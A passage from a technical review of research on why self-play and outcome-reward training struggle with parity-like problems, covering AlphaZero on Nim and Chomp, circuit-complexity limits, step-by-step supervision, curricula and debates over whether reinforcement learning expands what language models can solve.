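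At the start of the seven-heap game, both networks were close to useless. The policy network spread its probability almost evenly, and the value network rated every result near zero. Three moves win, but the paper lists one of them incorrectly, as taking seven counters from the heap of 9 when the nim-sum requires taking three. The other two are listed correctly, and each got only about 1% of the visits after four million simulations.

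### Champions and experts

Zhou and Riis call a player a champion if it gets the best possible result from the standard starting position against any opponent, and an expert if it plays correctly in every position that can arise. A champion may play badly in most positions, because it can steer the game away from them.

An extreme example is a board with one heap of two counters and 100 heaps of one. The winning first move is to take both counters from the heap of two. After that, every move removes a heap of one, so neither player can change the result. A program can become a champion by memorising that single move. To become an expert, it must also handle boards with the heap of two and any number of heaps of one, which requires knowing whether that number is odd or even.

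Zhou and Riis looked for similar gaps in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine modelled on AlphaZero. They tested it on a chess position that imitates a small game of Nim. Leela's policy network gave a losing pawn move a probability of 50.4% and the winning move 20.7%, but the value network rated the winning move highly and the search found it within three simulations. In a position from a real game, the engine missed a forced checkmate in five moves after examining over a million positions. Conventional engines usually find such checkmates almost immediately.

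The missed checkmate doesn't clearly involve parity, and the policy network had ranked the winning first move second, at 16.5%. Strong programs show the same kind of gap in other games that aren't impartial. *Limitations in Planning Ability in AlphaZero* reports that an AlphaZero program played 4-in-a-row strongly but failed 93% of puzzles. Ars Technica's *Figuring out why AIs get flummoxed by some games* (2026) describes Go positions from which a player would lose to a relative newcomer but easily beat a program like DeepMind's. *Road to Perfection* (2021) argues that chess and Go engines must still make mistakes, because their games against themselves have varied results, while perfect players would get the same result every time.

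A program trained mainly on games from one starting position can therefore have blind spots in any large game, even one without parity. Parity makes knowledge of similar positions much less helpful. In chess, a position with one pawn moved usually has a similar value, while in Nim, removing one counter from a losing position always makes it winning.

### Was parity the cause?

Zhou and Riis ran two control experiments on five heaps. In the first, they replaced the networks with lookup tables that stored a separate policy and value for every position, and kept the rest of the training the same. Both tables reached about 80% accuracy, which was about twice that of the policy network but no better than that of the value network.

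The policy result shows that self-play on five heaps produced good enough information for a learner that memorises each position separately. The network did worse because it has to use the same parameters for every position. That fits the parity explanation, but it also fits a network that is too small or poorly tuned. The value result supports neither explanation, especially since always answering "winning" would have scored 90%.

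The second control changed the rules so that one player could take counters only from the heaps of 1, 5 and 9, and the other only from the heaps of 3 and 7. The best strategy is then to take one counter at a time, to avoid running out of moves first. The program learned this within ten rounds of training, which shows that the code and the way it represents the board can work. But this is weak evidence about parity, because the new game is so easy that a player can follow the best strategy without any information about the position. A fairer comparison would be a game whose winning moves depend on every heap but not on parity.

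The main experiment was also small. The LSTM had a single layer with a memory of 128 numbers. Training used 50 to 100 simulations per move, compared with 800 when AlphaZero learned chess. If each round used 100 new games, as the paper seems to describe, 500 rounds would amount to 50,000 games, compared with tens of millions for AlphaZero in chess. Zhou and Riis say that adjusting the settings helped little, but they acknowledge that they didn't search the settings exhaustively and that they left several improved versions of AlphaZero untested. They were trying to diagnose a difficulty, not to prove that such programs can't learn Nim.

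The theorems on gradient training don't predict failure on boards this small. With seven heaps, each digit of the nim-sum is the parity of at most seven bits, and seven bits have only 128 possible combinations. The network's task was harder because its input represented individual counters instead of binary numbers, which made the last digit of the nim-sum the parity of up to 49 counters. Even so, an LSTM can learn parities of about that length in favourable conditions, so something else probably contributed.

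### Wrong labels from weak play

Self-play training probably failed partly because it produces wrong labels. If a player in a winning position makes a mistake and loses, self-play labels the position as losing. Suppose 80% of positions in early games are winning for the player to move. Since about half the labels are losses, at least 30% of the labels must be wrong.

In *Exploring Parity Challenges in Reinforcement Learning through Curriculum Learning with Noisy Labels*, Zhou and Riis (2023) measured how many wrong labels an LSTM can tolerate when it learns parity. They trained it on strings of 20 to 100 items, mixing mostly empty strings with mostly full ones, which makes parity easier to learn. To imitate a program whose play improves, they made some labels wrong at the start and reduced the number as the network became more accurate. The network had to exceed 95% accuracy within 7.5 million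 training steps.

With strings of length 20, the network still learned when 45% of the labels were wrong at first. With strings of length 100, it failed if more than 5% were wrong. When all the labels were correct, it could learn parity on long strings, though fewer of the ten runs succeeded as the strings grew. So an LSTM can represent long parities and sometimes find them by gradient training, but it tolerates fewer wrong labels as the strings get longer.

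This may explain why training went better with five heaps (25 counters) than with seven (49). The experiment doesn't test this directly, because it involved no games and assigned the wrong labels at random. In self-play, wrong labels probably cluster on positions that the program repeatedly misplays, and more data doesn't average out these recurring errors as it does random ones.

### A limit on shallow circuits

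Riis gives a different explanation, based on what a network can represent rather than what it can learn. It uses two classes of circuit from complexity theory, AC⁰ and TC⁰. AC⁰ circuits consist of AND, OR and NOT gates. They have a fixed number of layers however long the input is, and their size grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Mathematicians proved in the 1980s that no such circuits can compute parity, which is whether the number of ones is odd or even, for inputs of every length. TC⁰ adds gates that check whether at least a given number of inputs are 1, which makes parity easy to compute. For three bits, the number of ones is odd if it is at least one but not at least two, or if it is at least three.

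Riis shows that one kind of simplified neural network is no more powerful than AC⁰. Each unit in it adds up weighted inputs and is active if the total reaches a threshold. The weights and thresholds come from a fixed list of values that doesn't grow with the input, so the number of active inputs needed to activate a unit has a fixed limit, say three. A circuit can use AND gates to check every group of inputs that would be enough, then combine the results with an OR gate. For a unit with 100 inputs, there are fewer than 170,000 groups of up to three. If the unit were instead active only when more than half of its 100 inputs were, the circuit would have to check about $10^{29}$ groups of 51.

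In a Nim position with one heap of two counters and any number of other heaps that each contain one counter or none, the only winning move shrinks the heap of two. It must leave one counter if the number of one-counter heaps is odd, and none if it is even. Choosing the winning move is thus the same as computing a parity, so a network limited to AC⁰ can't play perfectly on boards of every size. Riis had the core proofs checked by computer.

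The argument explains little about the failed training runs. Its simplified model doesn't cover ordinary networks, which adjust the scale of their signals to the size of the input and have thresholds that can grow. It also doesn't cover recurrent networks whose number of steps grows with the board, such as the LSTM in Zhou and Riis's experiments. The impossibility applies only as boards grow without limit, and for any particular board, some circuit plays perfectly. Riis states that AC⁰ doesn't determine what networks can learn in practice.

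### Giving the network more to work with

Even so, the argument suggests practical remedies, one of which is to show the network the previous position as well as the current one. If the previous nim-sum was zero and the opponent then changed one heap, the current nim-sum depends only on that heap's old and new sizes. Suppose a player leaves heaps of 3, 5 and 6, which have a nim-sum of zero, and the opponent reduces the 5 to 4. Adding 5 and 4 in binary without carrying gives 1, so the player needs to reduce a heap whose old and new sizes also give 1 when added this way. Reducing the 3 to 2 does this, and the resulting heaps of 2, 4 and 6 have a nim-sum of zero.

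Riis tested this on 20 heaps of up to 15 counters, using a million positions labelled with their correct moves. A network that saw only the current position chose a winning move about 8% of the time, close to the rate expected from guessing among the 15 possible non-zero nim-sums. A network that saw both positions did so 99.998% of the time.

This network's learning stalled near 54% for a while, and almost all its mistakes at that stage came from the last binary digit. The result comes from one training run, with correct moves supplied as labels. The method also has to start from a position with a nim-sum of zero, so it doesn't provide the first winning move from an unfamiliar position.

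Another remedy is to play out many simple moves instead of judging the position in one step. If both players always take one counter, the player who starts wins exactly when the total number of counters is odd, which gives the last binary digit of the nim-sum. Riis defines three more playing rules that together reveal the other digits for heaps of up to 15. Networks that imitated all four rules correctly classified 2,000 positions as winning or losing, while one rule alone got 76.8% right. But two of the imitations matched the correct outcome only about 74% of the time, so the test doesn't show that the networks recovered every digit.

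A network could also, in principle, read one heap at a time and update a running nim-sum, as the deep-learning researcher John Schulman suggested in 2017 in reply to the original challenge. In letters in *NIM/Deep Learning* (Friedman, 2017), he reports that two kinds of network learned the nim-sum of up to ten heaps, with heap sizes of up to five binary digits, when he trained them on correct answers. He saw no fundamental reason why self-play couldn't work too, but expected it to need a huge number of games. In *NIM/AI challenges* (Friedman, 2017), he proposes a harder test, in which a program trains on small boards and then plays larger ones. Success on the larger boards would suggest that the program had found the rule.

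These experiments show that networks can learn the nim-sum or a winning response if they are trained on the right answers. Riis leaves open whether self-play can find those answers on its own.

### Chomp

In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) tested some of these ideas on Chomp, another impartial game. The game starts with a rectangle of squares. On each turn, a player chooses a square and removes it along with every square that is neither above it nor to its left. The player who takes the top-left square loses.

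The first player can win on every board with more than one square. If removing only the bottom-right corner wins, the first player can do that. If it doesn't, the opponent has a winning reply, and the first player can open with that move instead. This leads to the same position because every first move removes the corner. The argument proves that a winning move exists but doesn't identify it, and nobody knows a simple rule for finding one on boards in general.

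Square boards are an exception. The first player takes the square diagonally next to the top-left corner, which leaves one row and one column of equal length. After that, the first player answers each move in the row with the same move in the column, and vice versa. In the sample games on 9-by-9 and 10-by-10 boards, the ordinary AlphaZero program played a winning move whenever it had one. We would expect this from a champion, because the opening leaves only a two-heap game of Nim.

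The ordinary program did much worse on boards that weren't square. Kong and colleagues compared it with a version that saw the three most recent positions, and with one that also learned from an exact solver, which marked the winning moves in positions from the program's own games during training. The table covers 60 test games for each version on each board. A move counts as correct if it keeps a win that was available.

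| Version | Correct moves, 9×10 | Games without a mistake, 9×10 | Correct moves, 10×11 | Games without a mistake, 10×11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 60.9% | 0 | 47.4% | 0 |
| Three positions | 48.3% | 0 | 46.3% | 0 |
| Solver's labels | 94.8% | 34 | 100% | 60 |

Seeing earlier positions didn't help in Chomp. Kong and colleagues explain that a Nim move changes the size of one heap, while a Chomp move removes a block of squares and can change the available moves across the whole board. So the difference between two Chomp positions doesn't give a simple clue to the right reply. This limits Riis's remedy to games where this difference is easy to compute, but it doesn't contradict his result for Nim.

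The solver's labels greatly improved the program's play but didn't make it an expert. On the 10-by-11 board, it played all 60 games from the start without a mistake, but chose correctly in only 29 of 35 positions reached by random moves. The samples are small and come from three training runs per version, so the exact success rates are uncertain. Starting the training games from many different positions might narrow this gap, but Kong and colleagues didn't test that.

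They also found wrong labels in self-play. In the ordinary program's games, the player to move won from 3.1% of the losing positions on the 9-by-10 board and 4.3% on the 10-by-11 board. The program that learned from the solver played far better, even though its rate on the smaller board was higher, at 14%. These figures cover only one kind of wrong label and only the end of training, when play had already improved, so they can't show how much harm wrong labels did earlier.

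The same comparison on Connect Four, which isn't impartial, gave a smaller improvement. The solver's labels raised the share of correct moves from 78.5% to 84.9%, and both versions made at least one mistake in every game. So the structure of impartial games isn't the only reason self-taught programs play imperfectly.

The Chomp results make it unlikely that limited network capacity was the main obstacle on these boards. Kong and colleagues kept the same network and search and added only the solver's labels, and the program then played faultlessly from the start of the 10-by-11 game. Ordinary self-play had not provided the information needed to find those moves. The labels provided it by directly identifying the right moves, but such labels are available only for games that people can already solve.

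## Does writing out the steps remove the obstacle?

Correct intermediate steps can help a language model much as the solver's labels helped with Chomp. Training on such steps helps a great deal with parity.

### One hard prediction or 25 easy ones

Suppose the hidden set contains 25 of 50 positions, and each training example shows the running parity of the hidden bits as well as the final answer. If $i_t$ is the $t$-th hidden position, the entries follow the rule

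$$z_t = z_{t-1} + x_{i_t} \pmod 2$$

and the last entry, $z_{25}$, is the answer. To predict an entry from the one before it, the learner only has to find one position out of 50. The entry changes exactly when the bit in that position is 1. A wrong position matches the changes in about half the examples, so the chance that it matches in 20 examples out of 20 is about one in a million. Averages reveal the right position too, because its correlation with the change is 1 and every other position's is 0. The learner therefore does 25 short searches instead of one search through $1.26 \times 10^{14}$ sets.

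*Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2022) gave the first proof that supervised steps let a neural network learn a problem that it can't learn without them. In the proof, a recurrent network learns the parity of a hidden half of the input bits. Its training examples include the parities of pairs of hidden bits, then of groups of four, and so on up to the whole set. With these steps, the network needs only polynomially many updates in the number of bits to learn the task, while gradient descent on the full data without them needs exponentially many for almost every hidden set.

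During training, the network reads the correct earlier steps (teacher forcing), but afterwards it has to rely on its own. Wies and colleagues prove that the error rate of the final answer is at most the sum of the error rates of the steps. A 32-bit string with 16 hidden positions takes 15 steps, so an error rate of 0.1% per step means the final answer is wrong at most 1.5% of the time. They also trained a transformer the size of BERT-base, an early language model, on this 32-bit task. It learned the task easily with the steps, but without them it had learned nothing after more than two million updates.

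The proof extends to every rule that a computer can work out in polynomial time. Such a computation breaks down into simple logical operations, and the result of each operation can serve as a step. These rules include pseudorandom functions, which no efficient method can learn from inputs and outputs alone. The steps make these functions learnable by revealing the results of operations that involve the secret key, so whoever writes the steps must already have the key.

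Kim and Suzuki (2024) proved in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* that a one-layer transformer can learn a parity of $d$ bits in a single update, using slightly more than $d^2$ examples that include the correct steps. Their transformer is heavily simplified. The component that turns two bits into their parity is built in, so training only has to find which two earlier entries to combine.

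In an experiment with 64 bits, half of them hidden, training on the answer alone failed, but teacher forcing, which supplies the correct earlier steps during training, worked. When the transformer instead had to build on its own earlier steps, early mistakes spoiled the later ones and its final answers never improved, even though training still scored every step. Kim and Suzuki fixed this with a filter that blocked later steps until the earlier ones were reliable.

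Correct steps can also fail to help if they come from different methods. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (Joshi, Magen and colleagues, 2026) studies rules that are easy to learn from one source's steps. It considers two sources that reach the same answers by different steps and cover different problems, with no easy way to predict which source covers a given problem. Assuming that certain cryptographic problems are hard, the paper proves that no efficient method can learn every such rule from the combined data, even if each example names its source. A learner can still fit the two sources separately and offer two answers, one of which will usually be right.

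### When only the answer earns a reward

These proofs assume that someone supplies the correct steps. Outcome reward doesn't supply them, so the model has to produce them in its own attempts. A model can do this if it saw some worked solutions before reinforcement learning began. In the parity experiments of Tsilivis and colleagues, a quarter of the 50-bit pretraining examples showed the running parity of all the bits.

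After pretraining, the models' most probable responses were no more accurate than chance, but randomly sampled responses were right about 62.5% of the time. The models wrote out the steps in a quarter of their responses, the same share as in the training data, and those responses were always right. In the other three quarters, the models guessed and were right half the time.

Tsilivis and colleagues then switched to GRPO and rewarded only the final answer. After very few further examples, the model's most probable response rose to 100% accuracy and grew from one token to 50.

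The earlier failure depended on how the researchers read out the answer. They used greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. Let $p$ be the share of worked solutions. A worked solution begins with the first bit of the string, because that is the first running parity. A bare answer matches the first bit half the time. The first bit is therefore always the more probable opening token, with probability $p + (1-p)/2 = (1+p)/2$. After that token, the probability of writing another entry instead of stopping is

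$$\frac{p}{(1+p)/2} = \frac{2p}{1+p}$$

This is more than one half only if $p$ is more than one third. With $p = 0.25$ it is 0.4, so greedy decoding copies the first bit and stops. In experiments with 25-bit strings, accuracy jumped from chance to nearly perfect once the share of worked solutions reached about one third, as the formula predicts.

So the model could already compute the parity before reinforcement learning began. A majority vote among 101 sampled responses would have been right more than 99% of the time. Reinforcement learning turned a working method the model already had into its default.

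### Doubling the odds

The mechanism is easiest to see in STaR, a training method that samples responses, keeps the correct ones and trains the model to imitate them. Worked answers are always right and bare guesses are right half the time, so the filter keeps all the worked answers and half the guesses. The share of worked answers rises from $p$ to $2p/(1+p)$, which means that the odds double:

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = 2 \cdot \frac{p}{1-p}$$

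The share starts at 1% and rises to about 2%, 4%, 7%, 14%, 24% and 39% after successive rounds. It passes one third in the sixth round, and greedy decoding then gives the worked answer every time.

Tsilivis and colleagues proved that pretraining followed by STaR learns parity efficiently in a simplified model built from linear predictors, provided that worked solutions aren't exponentially rare in the data. In the proof, a worked answer is rewarded only if every step is right, while the GRPO runs rewarded the final answer alone. The difference matters when the steps are unreliable. If only the final answer is rewarded and worked answers are right with probability $q$, the odds of a worked answer over a guess are multiplied by $2q$ in each round, so worked answers that are right only half the time don't become more common relative to guesses. In the experiments, starting reinforcement learning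 too early in pretraining could produce long responses that were still wrong.

Filtering works slowly on parity because guesses succeed so often. If a guess is right with probability $g$, each round of filtering multiplies the odds of a worked answer over a guess by $1/g$. A guess at the product of two five-digit numbers is right about once in $10^{10}$ attempts, so one round would leave almost only worked answers. In the paper's tests on five-digit multiplication, greedy accuracy was close to zero when few of the pretraining examples were worked solutions, and reinforcement learning raised it to nearly 100%. With seven-digit numbers and worked solutions in 10% of the pretraining examples, none of three models learned the steps in pretraining, and reinforcement learning then failed too.

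If worked answers are rare at the start, training needs only a few more rounds, provided it samples some of them. Starting from a share of one in a million, 19 rounds would be enough. But the STaR experiments used 3,200 responses per round, and at that share more than 99% of rounds would contain no worked answer. If the share were $2^{-50}$, the model would have to write about $10^{15}$ responses to produce one. Coverage in the earlier sense is high here, since half of all guesses are correct, but the worked answers that training should reinforce almost never appear.

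### Easy problems in place of worked solutions

A model can also find a step-by-step method without seeing worked solutions if some of its training problems are easy enough. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a task called chain identification. The model reads a shuffled list of arrows, which form two separate chains of $n$ points each, and then a starting point. It must name the last point of the chain containing the starting point. It may write other points first, and the attempt ends when it writes the last point of either chain. The reward is 1 if that point is correct and 0 otherwise.

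A shallow transformer can represent parity without written steps, but it probably can't represent chain identification. Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't solve the task for chains of every length without written steps, unless the circuit class TC⁰ equals NC¹, a class whose circuits may get slightly deeper as the input grows. Most complexity theorists believe the two classes differ. With written steps, one layer is enough, because the model can follow the arrows one at a time. It can also earn nearly the full reward by wandering back and forth along the right chain until it reaches the end, so the reward doesn't require an efficient method.

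The analysis of training assumes a one-layer transformer that starts with a slight preference for following arrows forwards. If a fixed share of the problems start within a few steps of the end of the chain, policy gradient takes time that grows as $n^2$ to teach the model to follow the arrows, and the trained model can solve problems from any starting point. But if every problem starts at least some fixed fraction of $n$ away from the end, the model's behaviour barely changes until training has run for a time exponential in $n$.

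This is because the untrained model often jumps to an unrelated point, after which it is equally likely to finish on either chain. If it jumps on a fifth of its steps, up to 33% of attempts that start five steps from the end reach it without a jump. From 50 steps away, at most 0.0014% do, so the success rate is within 0.0007 percentage points of 50%. A slightly stronger preference for forward steps then has almost no effect on the average reward. As with parity, about half the attempts succeed, but they provide almost no information about how to improve the model.

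Ran-Milo and colleagues tested the prediction on language models with a harder task, in which the model reads a set of equations and works out the value of one variable. Reinforcement learning rewarded the correct answer and the required format. One experiment used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a general-purpose model. The other used a small model pretrained on worked solutions to easier versions of the task, which require less reasoning.

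| Starting model | Difficulty of training problems | Difficulty of test problems | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 15 only | 15 | 52.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 1 to 15 | 15 | 96.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 1 to 10 | 15 | 91.6% |
| Pretrained on easier versions | 20 only | 20 | 43.15% |
| Pretrained on easier versions | 1 to 20 | 20 | 84.77% |
| Pretrained on easier versions | 1 to 17 | 20 | 78.68% |

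Qwen did far better on level 15 problems after training on levels 1 to 10 than after training on level 15 itself. Including easy problems also improved accuracy substantially in a comparison that kept the number of difficulty levels, the share of problems at the hardest level and the training budget the same, so the benefit didn't come only from variety. But training only on very easy problems failed.

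These results support the theory's advice about training data more strongly than its claim that learning is impossible without easy problems. An accuracy of 52.9% is probably well above guessing when the answer is a number, so training on hard problems plateaued instead of failing completely. The theorem also covers a far simpler model, trained using exact gradients and with only some of its weights allowed to change, though smaller experiments suggest most of these restrictions aren't essential.

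The spacing between difficulty levels may matter as well. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) analyses training with outcome reward on a mixture of short and long tasks. The model learns the short tasks first, then the longer ones. If the gap between levels is large, progress stalls for a long time before accuracy on the longer tasks jumps.

For parity, starting with easier problems can even replace written steps. Gatmiry, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Learn Your Own Thoughts*, trained a one-layer transformer on 20-bit strings with ten hidden positions, using only the final answers. The parity got longer at each stage. After each stage, the vector the model computed just before its answer became an extra input for the next stage. This vector carried the parity learned so far, so the model only had to add the next bit. The model stayed almost perfectly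 accurate through all 20 stages. Without the extra inputs, the same sequence of problems worked less and less well as the parity grew, and a model trained on the full problem from the start never beat chance.

### Revealing part of the solution

If a task has no easy versions, a trainer who has full solutions can make it easier by revealing part of them. Amani, Lotfi and colleagues (2025), in *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales*, tested this on a task called chain-of-parities. For each bit $x_i$ of the input, the model writes a free bit $y_i$, which can be 0 or 1, and then a check bit

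$$z_i = z_{i-1} + y_i + x_i \pmod 2$$

with $z_0 = 0$. For the input 1 0 1 and free bits 0 1 1, the check bits are 1 0 0. With 16 input bits, a model that knows only the format gets every check bit right once in 65,536 attempts.

Amani and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on 1,024 solved examples, which taught it the format but not the rule. They then used reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a fully correct response and 0.1 for the right format. The reward stayed at 0.1 throughout. So written solutions aren't enough if there are too few of them for the model to learn the individual steps.

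Their own method, AdaBack, starts each attempt partway through a known solution. If the average reward on a problem reaches a threshold, the method reveals less of the solution next time, and otherwise it reveals more. When only the last free bit and check bit are missing, a guess succeeds half the time. The model can try both values of the free bit, and it earns the reward for both only if it changes the check bit too. A written solution contains only one of the two values, so the model can't make this comparison by studying it. Once the model gets the last pair right reliably, it can practise the last two pairs, and so on back to the beginning. The model learned the whole task in under 700 iterations.

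Both methods had the same 1,024 solutions, so the comparison is fair. But ordinary reinforcement learning would succeed once in 65,536 attempts at this length, so it might have worked with a much larger budget. At 50 bits, it would need about $10^{15}$ attempts per success.

The gains on mathematics problems were smaller. On a test that joined pairs of school problems, the same model scored 6.9% after fine-tuning followed by ordinary reinforcement learning, and 11.3% after fine-tuning followed by AdaBack. AdaBack gave no benefit when the model could already solve nearly all its training problems.

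### From written steps to a single step

Writing out steps takes time on every problem, but a model can sometimes learn to do without them. In *Learning through Internalization*, Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026) proved this for a hidden parity in a simplified one-layer transformer. The trainer first shows the model the full running parity, then removes its entries one at a time, starting with the first.

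The model begins by copying the first hidden bit. When that entry is removed, the model has to produce the second entry directly from the string. It already uses the first hidden position, so it only has to find the second. Each further removal requires it to find one more position. At the end, the model computes the parity in a single step, and the total training time is polynomial in the number of bits. So a model that can't learn a rule from answers alone may still be able to compute it in one step after different training.

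In a related experiment, an ordinary two-layer network learned a parity of 12 hidden positions out of 25, even though 10% of the labels were wrong. Direct training failed, but the network succeeded when the trainer first gave it the partial parities as extra inputs and then blanked them out one by one.

Absorbing the steps can also make a model less reliable on unfamiliar inputs. In the paper's experiments, transformers failed to learn to add up to 25 numbers modulo $n$ when trained on answers alone. They succeeded with written steps, and often still succeeded after the steps were removed. But far fewer models coped with inputs whose totals were distributed differently from those in training once they stopped writing the steps, which suggests that they had learned shortcuts. The proof avoids this problem because the component that tells odd sums from even ones is built in. The steps were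 also harder to absorb for addition modulo 11 or 13 than modulo 14 or 15, perhaps because a count modulo 15 splits into separate counts modulo 3 and 5.

### What the learner needs to start with

Letting a model write out steps doesn't by itself make a rule like parity learnable from outcome reward. The model could write almost anything before its answer, and if its guesses are right half the time whatever it writes, the reward doesn't favour the useful steps. Training needs some worked solutions, easy problems or partly revealed solutions to get started.

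Worked and partly revealed solutions both require someone who can already solve the problems. Easy problems need only correct answers, so they are the most promising source of a rule that nobody has found yet. But they help only if the steps that solve them also work on the hard problems. They do in chain identification, because following an arrow is the same operation at every distance from the end. In Chomp, people can solve small boards completely, but no one has found a rule in those solutions that works on large boards in general.

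## Does pretraining remove the limits or move them?

Nim's winning rule has been in print since 1901. Pretraining text almost certainly contains it many times, so a language model may recall it. The model can then easily apply the rule by writing the heap sizes in binary and adding them one column at a time. AlphaZero-style programs had to discover the rule from wins and losses, so their failure is weak evidence about how a language model would play.

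Similarly, playing ordinary Nim well doesn't show that a model could have found the rule. Changing the game, for example by disguising it, helps to tell recall from reasoning. Players could move tokens along tracks towards the end instead of removing counters from heaps. A token nine squares from the end behaves like a heap of nine, so the nim-sum still gives the winning moves, but the model has to notice that the game is Nim.

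Altering the rules is a harder test. Suppose players may take only one or two counters per turn. The value of a heap is then the remainder after dividing its size by 3, and a player wins by making the nim-sum of these remainders zero. With heaps of 1, 2 and 4, the winning move in ordinary Nim is to take one counter from the heap of 4, which leaves 1, 2 and 3. In the altered game this move loses, because the opponent can take one counter from the heap of 2. The only winning move is to take the whole heap of 2.

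If a model plays the ordinary game well but the altered game badly, it has probably memorised the nim-sum rule without the theory behind it. If it plays both well, it may have worked out the new rule, recalled the general theory of impartial games, or, if it can run code, computed the values of small positions and spotted the pattern. None of these explanations requires the model to have learned the rule from outcome reward. To test what outcome reward can add, researchers need a task that the model fails before training, and they disagree about what happens when they train it on one with outcome reward.

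### Do trained models solve more problems?

Yue and colleagues started the current dispute with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). They compared base models with versions trained on outcome reward, allowing up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained versions did better with one attempt, but with many attempts the base models solved as many problems or more. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, notes that this pattern held across training algorithms, model families and kinds of task. Yue and colleagues concluded that training keeps a model within the range of solutions its base model can already produce.

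Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, found the same pattern when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, on about 7,500 competition problems. The table gives pass@k on MATH-500, a set of 500 other problems of the same kind, for the base model and the version trained with GRPO.

| Attempts per problem | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
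|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 64.5% | 83.8% | 90.8% | 94.0% | 96.2% |
| After GRPO | 77.5% | 84.6% | 88.3% | 91.0% | 93.0% |

The curves can cross because training can raise the average success rate while making some rarely solved problems practically unsolvable. A base model that solves a problem 2% of the time will almost certainly solve it within 256 attempts. If training makes that problem practically unsolvable, the expected number of problems solved falls by only about 0.02 at pass@1 but by almost 1 at pass@256.

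Researchers call this sharpening, meaning that training concentrates probability on answers the model already tends to give. Sharpening alone can raise scores. Some Qwen models improve at mathematics even when the rewards are random and so contain no information about which answers are right. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) traces this effect to narrow training data. If every training problem is mathematical and the right answer is already the most likely one, random rewards reinforce it more often than any other. Training with random rewards on a broad mix of prompts made models worse.

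One objection to the comparison at large $k$ is that lucky answers inflate pass@k. Several of these studies use AIME, an American mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Random guessing would produce a given answer about 23% of the time in 256 guesses and 64% of the time in 1,024. A base model whose wrong answers vary widely benefits more from luck than a trained model that keeps repeating the same wrong answer. Cai and colleagues cite more favourable results for reinforcement learning from evaluations that include the reasoning as well as the answer.

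Luck probably isn't the whole explanation. In tests by Yuan and colleagues, REINFORCE lowered pass@256 from 78.5% to 68.7% on OlympiadBench, where the answers are more varied and harder to guess. The base model's scores also rose on every benchmark when they accepted a correct answer in any boxed expression in the response, so part of the gain from a short training run may come from learning to present answers in the form the grader accepts.

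Even if the base model's advantage at large $k$ is real, training could still make some problems solvable for the first time. Pass@256 can fall despite these gains if the model loses more problems than it gains. Problems that the base model never solves therefore make it easier to study whether outcome reward can expand what a model solves.

### Starting from zero successes

Clay and colleagues measured how the starting success rate affects training on a deliberately trivial task, in which models were rewarded for producing the exact words of a particular film quotation. Qwen2-7B, which started at about 3.5%, learned to produce the quotation reliably after a plateau of 40 steps. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B started at about 0.5% and never learned. Even at 0.5%, about one in 25 groups of eight attempts contains a success, so the threshold isn't fixed and a longer run might have worked.

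They conclude that the limit applies only to sparse rewards, and that a reward for getting closer to the target can teach a response that the model almost never produces. For the quotation, they measured closeness by the number of edits needed to turn the response into the target. Computing that number requires knowing the target, so the result shows that a model can learn something new from rewards, but not that it can discover something its trainer doesn't know.

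A search task gives a more informative test. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) gave a model a list of connections forming a star, with several branches leaving a central point, and asked it to write out the path from the centre to a given end point. The hard version had ten branches with ten points each, and Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never solved it. A model that could follow branches without mistakes would succeed one time in ten by picking a branch at random, so this model failed at carrying out the search rather than at finding a hidden rule.

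Prakash and Buvanesh tried four training methods on the hard version, and all four scored zero:

- Ordinary outcome reward, using a variant of GRPO.
- VinePPO, which scores each step by finishing the attempt several times from before and after it.
- A method that rewards steps from which a second model is more likely to succeed.
- A method that aims for at least one success among several attempts, to encourage variety.

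VinePPO failed because none of its completions succeeded, so every step scored zero. To help the third method, Prakash and Buvanesh supplied second models that could solve 65% or 85% of the hard problems. At least half the steps then received useful scores, but the model in training began repeating characters or words. Prakash and Buvanesh suspect that the second models worked too differently from the model in training. So a process reward can fail even when it comes from a model that can solve the task.

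Changing the training problems worked after changes to the training method had failed. When half the problems had five branches of five points, ordinary outcome reward taught the model to solve the hard version. With two other kinds of easier problem, the model solved only the easy half of the training data. When the easier problems had two branches of five points, it often explored only two branches before answering. When they had five branches of two points, it looked up the answer in the list and never learned to backtrack. A mixture of all four versions also worked, so the trainer didn't need to know in advance which problems would help.

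One of the second models had trained only on stars with five branches of five points, yet it solved about 65% of the hard problems. This is strong evidence that, by training on easier problems, it learned a search procedure that also works on larger stars. The failures are less conclusive because each run used one small model, groups of only five attempts and at most 24 hours or 1,000 updates.

### Partial credit followed by a sudden rise

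In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) built a test that resembles Nim with altered rules. They took the mechanics of Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. They wrote new puzzles and invented a text notation for the answers, so a model couldn't recall the solutions from pretraining. Each solution is a small program whose parts either remove a colour from the front of the tape and choose a route based on it, or add a colour to the end.

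In the main family of puzzles, the model must write a program that accepts exactly those tapes that contain a given sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the test puzzles in 128 attempts at each. Training on 742 similar puzzles with an all-or-nothing reward produced no improvement. Rewarding the fraction of tests passed helped for about 100 steps, but then progress levelled off with almost no complete solutions. This can happen because partial credit also rewards approaches that don't lead to a full solution. For example, if half the test tapes should be rejected, a program that rejects every tape gets half marks.

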